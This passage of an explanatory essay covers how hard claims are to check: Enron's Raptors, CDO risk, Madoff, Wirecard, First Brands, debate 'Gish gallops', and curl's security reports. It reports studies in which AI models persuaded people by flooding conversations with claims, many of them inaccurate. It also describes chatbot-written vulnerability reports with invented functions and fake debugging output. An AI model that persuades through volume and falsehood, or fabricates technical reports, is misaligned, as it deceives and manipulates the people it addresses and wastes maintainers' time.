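Even a low rate of false warnings causes trouble when serious errors are rare. Suppose a journal runs a tool on 1,000 papers, 50 of which have a serious error. If the tool catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers, the editors will get 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. They can manage this if each warning identifies a particular line, as in the AI checks of mathematics papers, because someone can confirm a bad multiplication in a minute. A warning that a dataset looks too tidy is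 much harder to settle, because someone has to ask for the original records and the author may refuse to provide them.

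## Financial fraud and risk hidden by complexity

Investors and lenders also have to judge totals whose underlying records they cannot see. A company's accounts are an argument that it is solvent, meaning it owns more than it owes. The totals depend on estimates of what its investments are worth, the estimates depend on contracts and invoices, and auditors check only a sample of those documents before vouching for the totals. The claim that a bond is safe can have as many layers. A rating agency grades the bond using a model of how thousands of loans will behave, and most buyers examine neither the loans nor the model.

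Complex financial arrangements can hide fraud from outsiders and risk from the people who created them. Enron's executives used them to conceal losses they knew about. Many of the bankers who built mortgage securities before 2008 misjudged the risk themselves and lost their own money.

### How Enron insured itself

The energy company Enron owned stakes in other businesses and had to report a loss when those stakes lost value. In 2000 it began setting up four financial vehicles, the Raptors, to insure it against these losses. *Report of the Special Investigation Committee* (Powers, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, describes how the first, Talon, worked.

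1. LJM2, an investment partnership run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, put $30 million into Talon. Enron put in a $50 million note and about $537 million of its own shares and rights to shares. In return, Talon promised to pay Enron $400 million.
2. Accounting rules let Enron treat Talon as a separate company if an outsider supplied at least 3% of its capital and stood to lose it. LJM2's $30 million was enough.
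3. Enron paid Talon $41 million for an option to sell it Enron shares, and Talon passed the $41 million on to LJM2. LJM2 had now received more than it put in, so it had little left to lose.
4. Talon promised to compensate Enron if certain investments lost value.
5. If those investments then fell by $100 million, Enron recorded a $100 million loss on them and a $100 million gain on Talon's promise, so its reported profit did not change.

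Talon had little except Enron shares to pay claims with, whereas a bank that sold Enron this insurance would have used its own money. If Talon owed Enron $400 million, the shares would cover the debt at their original price, but at half that price they would be worth about $268 million, leaving Talon more than $130 million short. In October 2000 Enron agreed to insure Talon, its own insurer, against the shares falling below $81.

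In 2001 Enron's investments and its share price fell together. The company propped up the Raptors with more shares, then closed them that autumn at an after-tax cost of $544 million. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2. The inquiry estimated that such deals had inflated a year's earnings by almost $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Fastow made $30 million from the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

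Enron disclosed in a note to its annual report for 2000 that it did business with partnerships run by a senior officer, and the note listed some of the deals. James Chanos, who ran an investment fund, told Congress that his staff read the note repeatedly and could not work out what the deals meant for Enron's finances. He bet against the company anyway, partly because it earned only about 7% on its capital, which was probably less than its cost of capital. He could make that comparison without understanding the Raptors, the entities Enron used in some of the deals.

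Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, did understand them. In August 2001 she correctly warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that Enron was covering its losses with its own shares. Lay had the company's regular law firm look into it, and the firm agreed not to second-guess the accounting. In October it reported that no wider investigation was needed.

### A safe bond made from risky loans

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, pools many loans and pays investors from the proceeds. It divides the investors into classes, called tranches, that take losses in a fixed order.

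In a simple example, a pool holds ten mortgages of $100,000 each. Each has a 10% chance of default, and a mortgage that defaults pays nothing. The junior tranche bears the first two defaults, the middle tranche bears the next two, and the senior tranche loses money only if five or more borrowers default. The table gives each tranche's chance of losing money under two assumptions. In the first, borrowers default independently. In the second, there is a 10% chance of a housing slump. Each borrower's chance of default is 37% in a slump and 7% otherwise, which still averages 10%.

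| Tranche | Independent defaults | Possible housing slump |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 65% | 56% |
| Middle | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Senior | 0.16% | 3.0% |

The slump gives defaults on any two mortgages a correlation of only 0.09, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always default together. Yet it makes the senior tranche 18 times as likely to lose money. The junior tranche becomes slightly safer, because defaults now tend to be either numerous or rare.

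A larger pool makes the mistake worse. With 100 such mortgages and a senior tranche that can absorb 25 defaults, the chance of a loss is about one in 240,000 if defaults are independent and one in ten if a slump is possible. Adding mortgages protects investors against one borrower's bad luck but not against a fall in house prices everywhere. An analyst who had data only from years of rising prices could easily have thought the correlation between defaults was close to zero.

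Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's gave CDOs with its top rating a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted. The agency had underestimated both how often borrowers would default and how likely they were to default together. Banks had also built new CDOs out of the middle tranches of older ones, so one wrong assumption could affect several layers of CDOs.

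Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept tens of billions of dollars' worth of senior tranches, which they would hardly have done if they had expected the tranches to fail. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong found that people who worked in mortgage securitization were no better at selling their own homes before the crash than lawyers or stock analysts who did not work in the housing business. Some bankers surely knew more than they told their customers, but the securitization workers do not seem to have seen the crash coming.

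### Bad loans that buyers cannot detect

A seller who knows which loans are bad can hide them in CDOs. Boing Boing (2009) gives the example of a seller who builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 classes of mortgages, including 100 bad classes. Each CDO contains 100 classes, and its senior tranche survives if no more than 20 of them fail. If the seller mixes the classes at random, a typical CDO gets about ten bad ones and nearly every senior tranche is safe. But a dishonest seller can put 25 bad classes into each of ten CDOs and sell their senior tranches at full price. The other 990 CDOs still contain almost ten bad classes each on average.

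Buyers can see what each CDO contains, but they don't know which classes are bad. To detect the trick, they would have to find ten CDOs with unusually many classes in common. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten CDOs out of 1,000, so they cannot try every combination. Computer scientists call this kind of search, for an unusually well-connected group in a large network, the densest subgraph problem.

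*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) proves that if no fast method can find such a group, buyers with realistic computers cannot tell the rigged CDOs from honest ones. In the usual economic theory, tranches protect uninformed buyers because the seller keeps the riskier part, where inside knowledge matters most, and sells the safer part. The paper shows that derivatives can instead make the seller's inside knowledge more costly to buyers.

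The theorem depends on an unproven assumption. One early reader, Michael Trick, objected that computers often solve problems that are hard in theory. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* replies that, under the assumption, typical, randomly generated cases are hard too, not only the worst ones. Even so, the assumption describes how difficulty grows with the problem's size, and a bank cannot use it to determine whether 1,000 CDOs are too many to check. Buyers could also avoid the problem by insisting that someone else assign the loans by lottery.

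Sellers could cheat more easily by withholding a simple fact than by giving investors a computing problem too hard to solve. In 2007 Goldman Sachs let the hedge fund manager John Paulson help choose the mortgage bonds behind a CDO called Abacus, which he was betting against. The investors had the full list of bonds, but Goldman did not tell them about Paulson's role. It paid $550 million in 2010 to settle the resulting case.

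### Madoff's missing options

Bernard Madoff told clients that he bought shares in large American companies and protected them with S&P 100 index options, which pay out when those shares fall. He reported gains of roughly 10% a year and almost no losing months. Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer had asked him to copy the strategy, concluded in 2000 that it was impossible.

In one argument, Markopolos used only public figures to show that Madoff's strategy could not be real. In 2005, he thought Madoff managed at least $20 billion. An S&P 100 option contract then covered about $55,000 worth of shares, so protecting $20 billion would have taken about 360,000 contracts, and Markopolos found that fewer than that existed. Madoff could say that he bought his options privately from banks, but Markopolos pointed out that the banks would then have had to protect themselves in the same market.

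Markopolos repeatedly sent his evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's firm without discovering that the trades were imaginary. Its Inspector General, David Kotz, found that the agency had received "more than ample information" from complaints to justify a thorough investigation, as quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009). He found no evidence that improper connections had influenced the staff.

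The staff mostly asked whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers, not whether he was trading at all. Examiners drafted a letter asking an outside body for his trading records but never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to review. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of who holds American shares. He later told Kotz that he had expected to be caught within days, but nobody called the company. On one date in 2005 he claimed to hold about $2.5 billion of shares for a single client fund, but his account held less than $25 million. The fraud lasted until he confessed in December 2008.

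### Asking the bank

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed when its auditor made that kind of inquiry. Wirecard said that trustees in Asia held €1.9 billion for it. The *Financial Times* had been questioning its accounts since 2015. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The regulator also banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they profit when a company's problems become public.

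For years, Wirecard's auditor, EY, accepted documents from a trustee without asking the bank directly. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money told EY that the documents were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within weeks. Its former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial since December 2022. He maintains that Wirecard's business with its Asian partners was real and that others stole the profits. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign that this business existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The court expects to give its verdict on January 14, 2027 (Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, 2026), so the trial will have taken far longer than the banks took to answer EY's question.

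Confirmation works only if the company cannot control the reply. Employees of the Italian food company Parmalat forged a letter in which Bank of America seemed to confirm that a subsidiary had almost €4 billion on deposit. Parmalat's auditors accepted the letter, and the bank disowned it in December 2003. Since 2025, stricter rules have required American auditors to either get confirmation of a company's cash from an outside party or look at that party's records directly. Neither check would have exposed the Raptors, because Talon did hold Enron's shares.

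### First Brands

First Brands, an American maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. Asking its customers about their invoices would have exposed only part of the alleged fraud. The company reported sales of about $5 billion a year. It had $12 million in cash and more than $9 billion in liabilities, according to *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026).

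First Brands raised money by selling its customers' unpaid invoices to lenders. Prosecutors allege that employees invented some invoices, inflated others and sold or pledged some of them more than once. Suppose a shop owes the company $1 million. A lender advances $900,000 on the invoice, and so does a second lender who doesn't know about the first. A lender who phones the shop will discover an invented invoice, but the shop will truthfully confirm one the company has pledged twice. To catch the double pledge, the lenders would have to compare their lists of invoices or use a shared register.

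The indictment also describes companies owned by the founder, Patrick James. They allegedly borrowed money against First Brands' inventory and passed the money on disguised as customer payments. Like Talon, these companies were separate only on paper. Employees allegedly kept "bridge" files that listed the true figures beside the false ones, so an insider could have exposed the fraud with one document. The alleged scheme ended when First Brands tried to refinance its debts and could not give the new lenders the financial information they wanted.

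James and his brother Edward, a former senior executive, pleaded not guilty in February 2026, Bloomberg Law reported, and the charges against them remain allegations. Stephen Graham, the former finance chief, pleaded guilty and agreed to testify against them (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands Ex-CFO Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers*, 2026). The judge first set the trial for July 13, but the radio station WFIW reported that the defense wanted to postpone it until early 2027 and that prosecutors objected. By then the government had handed over about seven million pages of documents. In June the brothers moved from home confinement to a curfew (Truck Parts & Service, *Former First Brands execs released from home confinement*, 2026).

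In August a bankruptcy judge rejected First Brands' plan to pay certain creditors with money from lawsuits it hoped to win, and ordered the company's liquidation instead (Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7*).

### Paying people to find fraud

To expose a fraud, someone needs both information about it and a reason to use that information. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

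When Markopolos wrote to the SEC, it could pay rewards only for information about insider trading. Since 2010 it has paid whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million, and in 2023 it awarded one person nearly $279 million. A reward of this size can compensate an employee for losing a career, but it also attracts weak and mistaken tips that SEC staff have to read. The Madoff case suggests that even good tips do little good if the staff do not follow them up.

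Short sellers earn money if a company's share price falls, so they do not need to convince a regulator. Karpoff and Lou found in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010) that bets against companies with false accounts typically began to rise about 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct. However, a short seller can also profit by spreading a false story and buying the shares back before anyone disproves it. Madoff's fund had no publicly traded shares, so nobody could sell it short.

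These studies cover only detected frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. They based this estimate on the intense scrutiny of companies that had to change auditors after Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed.

### Making executives sign

After Enron, Congress required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally. Anyone who knowingly signs a false certification can go to prison. The law was meant to stop executives from claiming that the accounts were too complicated for them to understand.

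The first big test of the certification requirement had a mixed result. Weston Smith, a finance chief at the hospital company HealthSouth, went to prosecutors in 2003 after certifying false accounts. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. But the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Certification can frighten a reluctant accomplice, but it won't stop a determined fraudster from signing. It also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, since a banker who believed in 2007 that senior tranches were safe could have signed sincerely.

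### The dog and the frisbee

Rules that limit a bank's borrowing can protect against sincere mistakes as well as lies. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that such rules should be simple. They thought bank regulators should learn from dogs, which can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running so that their angle of gaze stays roughly constant. They estimated that working out whether a large bank had enough capital took a handful of calculations under the international rules of 1988 and more than 200 million under the rules that replaced them.

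The complex rules weight each asset by its estimated risk. Suppose a bank holds $80 billion in top-rated senior CDO tranches with a weight of 7% and $20 billion in ordinary loans with a weight of 100%, and has $3 billion in capital. Its weighted assets are 0.07 × 80 + 20 = $25.6 billion, so its capital ratio is about 12%, well above the usual minimum of 8%. The simple alternative, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total unweighted assets and comes to 3%. If the tranches lose 4% of their value, the bank loses $3.2 billion and is insolvent. A regulator who doesn't understand CDOs can still see from the leverage ratio that losing more than 3% of its assets would make the bank insolvent.

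Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio predicted which ones would fail in the crisis better than the risk-weighted ratio did. Critics reply that this was a single crisis, and that most of these banks had no reason to manipulate a ratio that their regulators ignored. If regulators relied on the leverage ratio alone, a bank would need as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so it might choose the loan for its higher return. In a 2017 study for the European Central Bank, Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang found that European banks with low leverage ratios took slightly more risk as the new leverage rule approached, but that their extra capital more than offset the added risk.

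International rules now use both ratios, so a bank that finds a way around one still has to satisfy the other. In late 2025 American regulators loosened the leverage rule for the largest banks, partly because it discouraged them from holding government bonds.

Both ratios also depend on honest and up-to-date values. Silicon Valley Bank reported a leverage ratio of about 8% at the end of 2022. Its government-backed bonds had lost about $15 billion in value as interest rates rose, nearly as much as its $16 billion of capital. Accounting rules let the bank leave that loss out of its capital because it planned to hold the bonds until they matured. The bank disclosed the loss in the notes to its accounts, so anyone could subtract it from the capital. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed.

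## Many weak arguments at once and the cost of answering them

A critic can spot twenty errors, each as easy to find as Silicon Valley Bank's losses, and still lose the argument because explaining them all takes longer than the audience will listen.

The anthropologist Eugenie Scott ran the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools. In the early 1990s she often heard from scientists who had agreed to debate creationists such as Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) describes debates in which the creationist talked for 45 minutes or an hour and made far more false claims than anyone could answer. Scott called this the "Gish Gallop".

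In one of her examples, a creationist says in one sentence that the evolutionist Stephen Jay Gould admitted that fossils do not support gradual evolution. The opposing scientist then has to explain that Gould was arguing about how fast species change, not whether they do, and that a scientist's fame does not make a claim true. Meanwhile, the audience is wondering about the claims that nobody has answered.

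According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini said in January 2013 that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it. This is now known as Brandolini's law. He had not measured the ratio, but it is convenient for working out what happens in a debate.

### Why more time does not help

If a claim takes one minute to make and ten minutes to refute, a speaker can make twenty claims in twenty minutes, but an opponent with the same time can refute only two. Refuting all twenty would take 200 minutes. However long the debate lasts, an opponent with equal time can refute only a tenth of the claims.

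A cleverer opponent would not do much better, because none of the errors is hard to find. A biologist with a recording of Gish's speech could list his mistakes over a weekend, whereas Simpson could not locate the bad step in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof.

Scott proposed a different format, in which the creationist would speak for ten minutes on a single topic, the scientist would reply for five minutes and the creationist would respond for two, and then they would swap roles. The limit to one topic helps because claims about the same topic often share a mistake, so one answer can cover several. Shorter speeches alone would not help, because the creationist could still make ten claims and the scientist could refute only half of one. Scott reports that Gish's institute always refused this format, which she took as a sign that it would work.

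She was willing to appear with creationists on radio, where she could interrupt. If a speaker has to wait for each claim to be answered, each claim and its answer take eleven minutes, so a forty-minute program has room for three claims. But an opponent can also interrupt a good argument until it becomes incoherent, and a moderator has to decide which interruptions are fair.

In a written exchange, a critic can complete 200 minutes of refutation in an afternoon. Critics can also reuse their answers. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that hosts Scott's article, keeps a numbered index of creationist claims with a short reply to each, so anyone who meets an old claim can post a link to the reply in ten seconds. This works only for claims that someone has made before, and readers still need time to read the replies.

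### Debating at 300 words a minute

In American policy debate, a contest for school and university teams, judges usually treat an argument as conceded if the other side does not answer it. Teams therefore try to make more arguments than their opponents have time to answer, and many speak at 300 words a minute or more, about twice the speed of conversation. In the usual high-school format, one team gives an eight-minute speech, takes a short round of questions, and then gives a five-minute speech. One opponent then has five minutes to answer both speeches.

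Good debaters handle many arguments at once by grouping them. If six arguments all assume that a new tax would pass, a debater can answer all six by giving one reason to think it would not. Both teams also know the rules and have trained for them, so the speed of delivery does not deceive either team, though an untrained listener may not be able to follow.

Organizers who wanted slower debates created new events. The National Forensic League, which runs American school contests, added one in 1979 and another in 2002, partly so that ordinary people could follow the debates. In the British parliamentary style, judges imagine themselves as informed voters and consider how much each argument matters. An unanswered argument about something trivial counts for very little, so debaters have much less reason to make dozens of them.

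### Exposing the method

Television producers often give a scientist and a science denier equal time. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) discusses giving each position weight in proportion to its evidence instead, for instance by inviting more scientists. In the example above, a second scientist with another twenty minutes would raise the number of answered claims from two to four. Someone also has to decide beforehand which side the evidence supports, which is easy for vaccines but not for a question that experts still dispute.

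Two of these three psychologists had already tested how a single scientist can respond to a science denier. In six online experiments with 1,773 people, published in 2019, participants heard or read a discussion with someone who argued against vaccination or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. A scientist then replied in one of three ways or did not reply. For example, if the denier demanded a vaccine that was 100% safe, the scientist could present the vaccine's safety record, point out that no medical product is 100% safe, or do both.

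The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Presenting the facts and exposing the denier's technique each reduced the damage by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the psychologists found no evidence that doing both worked better than doing one. In five of the six experiments, the discussion still left people less favorable to the scientific position than before, even when a scientist took part.

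Exposing the technique is an appealing response to a Gish gallop because the same few techniques recur. The psychologists counted five, including fake experts and conspiracy theories, so a scientist can prepare five replies instead of hundreds. However, the denier in their published sample dialogue presses only one demand, so the experiments do not show how well this approach works against many arguments at once.

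Their results also qualify Scott's advice to turn down most debates. Declining helps if the organizers then cancel the event, but makes things worse if the denier speaks alone.

### Do more arguments persuade?

In a 1984 study, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam, with some students getting strong arguments and others weak ones. Students who thought the exam would not affect them agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. For students who expected to take the exam, adding arguments increased agreement only when the arguments were strong. Making many weak arguments at once should therefore work best on people with little at stake.

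Chatbots can produce claims faster than any debater. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested how well 19 AI models could change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible.

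Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the claims also became less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Under the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

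The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. A model told to supply more facts may run out of good ones.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information instruction in two experiments with 19,145 Americans and found that it did not make the models more persuasive overall. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but GPT-5 changed opinions by 11 percentage points with it and 20 without it. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. However, the experiments covered only two issues, and Chen and colleagues had an AI rate the use of evidence from 1 to 5 instead of counting claims. The results give good reason to doubt that one instruction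 suits every model, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that the number of claims matters.

The best evidence on volume of argument comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and research them in advance. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

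That limit changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

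None of these people heard from an opponent, who might have caught some of the false claims. A warning may also help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot persuaded people less when they learned it was meant to persuade them. That chatbot made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 experiments.

### A gallop or a strong case?

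Scott's side also depends on many arguments. She notes that evolution draws on astronomy, physics, chemistry, geology and other fields, and a creationist with an hour to answer arguments from all of them could complain of a gallop. NCSE quotes her as saying in 2023 that the galloper's information may be "accurate or not". *Gish gallop*, an article on the term's history, calls a torrent of accurate and relevant facts "squid ink". But people who disagree about the facts will disagree about which term applies, and someone losing to a strong case can call it a gallop to avoid answering it.

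Many weak arguments can add up to a strong one. Suppose a conclusion starts at a probability of 1%, and twenty independent pieces of evidence are each 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and raise the probability to 97%. If fifteen of them are worthless, the other five raise the probability only to 7%. If all twenty repeat a single source, they count as one piece of evidence and raise the probability only to 1.5%.

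A critic can tell these cases apart by drawing five of the twenty claims at random and checking whether each is true, relevant and independent of the others, which takes 50 minutes instead of 200. If ten of the twenty are bad, the chance that all five are good is less than 2%. A critic who finds five good claims should stop complaining about the number and answer the case. If most of the five fail, the critic can fairly ask the speaker to defend the rest before anyone spends more time on them.

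Sampling was not enough to certify Hales's proof, and checking only a sample of a speaker's arguments can miss one decisive argument among nineteen bad ones. The critic should therefore also ask the speaker to name the strongest claim, and check it. A speaker who moves on to the next claim with the same confidence after that one is refuted is probably using a Gish gallop.

### The curl reports

Checking a sample works when many claims support one conclusion. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet with billions of installations, can't rely on it because each security report may describe a different flaw, and ignoring a real one could put users at risk.

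For more than six years, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project was getting three or four reports a week. Assessing each one took between a few hours and several days and usually occupied several of the security team's seven members.

Chatbots made up many of the vulnerability reports submitted in 2025. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one that described a flaw in a function that did not exist, a crash that had never happened, and included fake debugging output. A chatbot can write such a report in seconds, but a maintainer has to search the code to find out that the function is missing.

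Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly helped somewhat. The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026. Later that month, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flood of reports had largely stopped. He was not sure why, because curl had changed its reporting website at the same time.

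The reports soon resumed, and most were good. In April, Stenberg said in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem. About 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, as in 2024, and more of the others identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By October the team was getting about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly update of October 24, 2026. If each took six hours, ten would take 60 hours, more than seven people could do in an eight-hour day.

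Some people tell Stenberg to ignore "slop" reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replies that the reports are typically correct, though far too wordy, and that ignoring real flaws would betray curl's users. Accurate reports also take longer to process than invented ones. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts put mathematicians in a similar position.

### Making the sender pay

Ending a bounty removes the reward for good reports along with the reward for guesses. A deposit is more selective. Suppose a project pays $1,000 for a real flaw and asks for $50 with each report, which it returns if the report is right. Someone whose reports are right 2% of the time would make $20 per report on average without the deposit. With it, they would lose $29:

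0.02 × $1,000 − 0.98 × $50 = −$29.

An expert who is right half the time would still make $475. But curl no longer pays rewards, so a deposit there would mostly discourage volunteers who earn nothing for being right.

Projects can also require a short program that demonstrates the flaw. This would have stopped the report about the nonexistent function. But AI systems can now write these programs too, and a working one proves only that there is a bug. Someone still has to work out whether an attacker could use the bug, and Stenberg says AI is bad at judging this.

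Stenberg has also considered a reputation system based partly on how reporters have behaved toward other projects. The team could then read reliable people's reports first, but a newcomer with a serious discovery would have to wait. In October, curl cut the number of proposed code changes each contributor can have open to two, so people have to finish one before sending more. A per-person rate limit does little, however, when hundreds of people run similar tools and each sends one report.

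Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the team could quickly place more than 90% of recent submissions below high severity. Reports of serious flaws stay private because attackers can read the public ones. In its disclosure policy, curl also asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-written explanations.

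A sender can choose to do more of the work. In late October, curl joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on November 5 it received a single email listing 45 possible vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that each came with a demonstration and many with a suggested fix. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which nobody at curl had analyzed when he wrote about the email two weeks later.

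## Burying evidence in documents and filings

Someone who wants a fact to go unnoticed can hand over the decisive document among half a million pages. The recipient will probably miss it, and the sender can truthfully tell a judge that the recipient had it. By contrast, the 45 possible vulnerabilities in curl's email each came with a demonstration, so the team knew where to look.

### Discovery

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company that sues a rival over a patent may have to hand over years of engineering notes and emails, including some that hurt its own case. The receiving side normally pays its own lawyers to read them, which gives a company with a damaging memo a reason to send far too many documents.

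Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34(b)(2)(E) limits a party's ability to bury evidence in the documents it produces. The party must either produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organize and label them to match the requests. The committee that drafted the 1980 version of the rule cited a report that some lawyers deliberately mixed critical documents with others to hide their importance.

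In *Pass & Seymour, Inc. v. Hubbell Inc.* (Peebles, 2008), a judge applied the rule to a patent suit. Pass & Seymour accused Hubbell of infringing fifteen patents on electrical safety devices. Hubbell made 72 requests for documents, and Pass & Seymour produced 405,367 pages in 202 unlabeled folders with no index. At ten seconds a page, one lawyer would need about 28 weeks of full-time work to read them.

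Pass & Seymour's lawyer said that the company kept its documents that way. Magistrate Judge David Peebles replied that the company had to prove this, and he doubted that it could. He ordered it to provide an index within thirty days. He thought a company should at least explain whose files the documents came from and how it had filed them. But he refused to make Pass & Seymour sort the pages under the 72 requests, which he called aggressive and broad.

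Courts are more tolerant of large electronic productions, though they disagree about how tolerant to be. In *Anderson Living Trust v. WPX Energy*, a federal court in New Mexico held that the duty to organize or label documents does not cover electronic files, according to K&L Gates' *Rule 34(b)(2)(E)(i) "Documents" Do Not Include ESI* (2014). eDiscovery Today's *No Further Organizing Needed for Production, Court Rules* (2024) reports a similar decision about emails by Judge Dudek, who reasoned that the requesting party can filter and sort electronic files at its own expense. But Judge Paul Grewal ruled that a "grab-bag of PDF and native files" did not satisfy Rule 34, JD Supra reported.

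### What the lawyers' searches missed

The tolerant decisions assume that people who can search a collection will find what matters in it. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested this assumption on just under 40,000 documents that a company's lawyers were using to defend a large lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. They revised each search until the lawyer was satisfied that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

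On average, the lawyers had found 20% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron estimated this by drawing random samples from promising parts of the collection that the searches had not retrieved. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their search results. The true figure was probably lower, because the estimate left out relevant documents elsewhere in the collection.

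The lawyers could see that about 79% of the documents they received were relevant (the search's precision), but not what share of all the relevant documents the search had found (its recall). If a search returns ten relevant documents, the results look the same whether it missed two others or two hundred.

The searches missed so much because people describe the same thing in different words. To find documents about an accident, the paralegals searched for the word "accident" and some relevant names. Critics of those responsible did call it an accident, but people who might be to blame tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with someone remarking that they all knew why they were there. This tact made the most damaging documents harder to find, even if none of these people meant to hide anything from a future lawsuit.

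Adding search terms to get a manageable number of results made matters worse. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one useful word, which appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of thinking of another, which appears in 60%. If these chances are independent, a search that requires both words will find a given relevant document with probability

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126,

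or about 13%. Salton (1986), in a reply to Blair and Maron, lists ways to widen a search, such as adding synonyms. A list of synonyms would catch "incident", but hardly anyone would think to add "what happened last week".

### Technology-assisted review

Since about 2010, lawyers have often used software that learns from examples instead of relying on search terms alone. In technology-assisted review, a lawyer marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns to distinguish the two groups. It ranks the remaining documents, the lawyer marks those near the top, and the program learns from the corrections. The lawyer stops when new batches contain few relevant documents.

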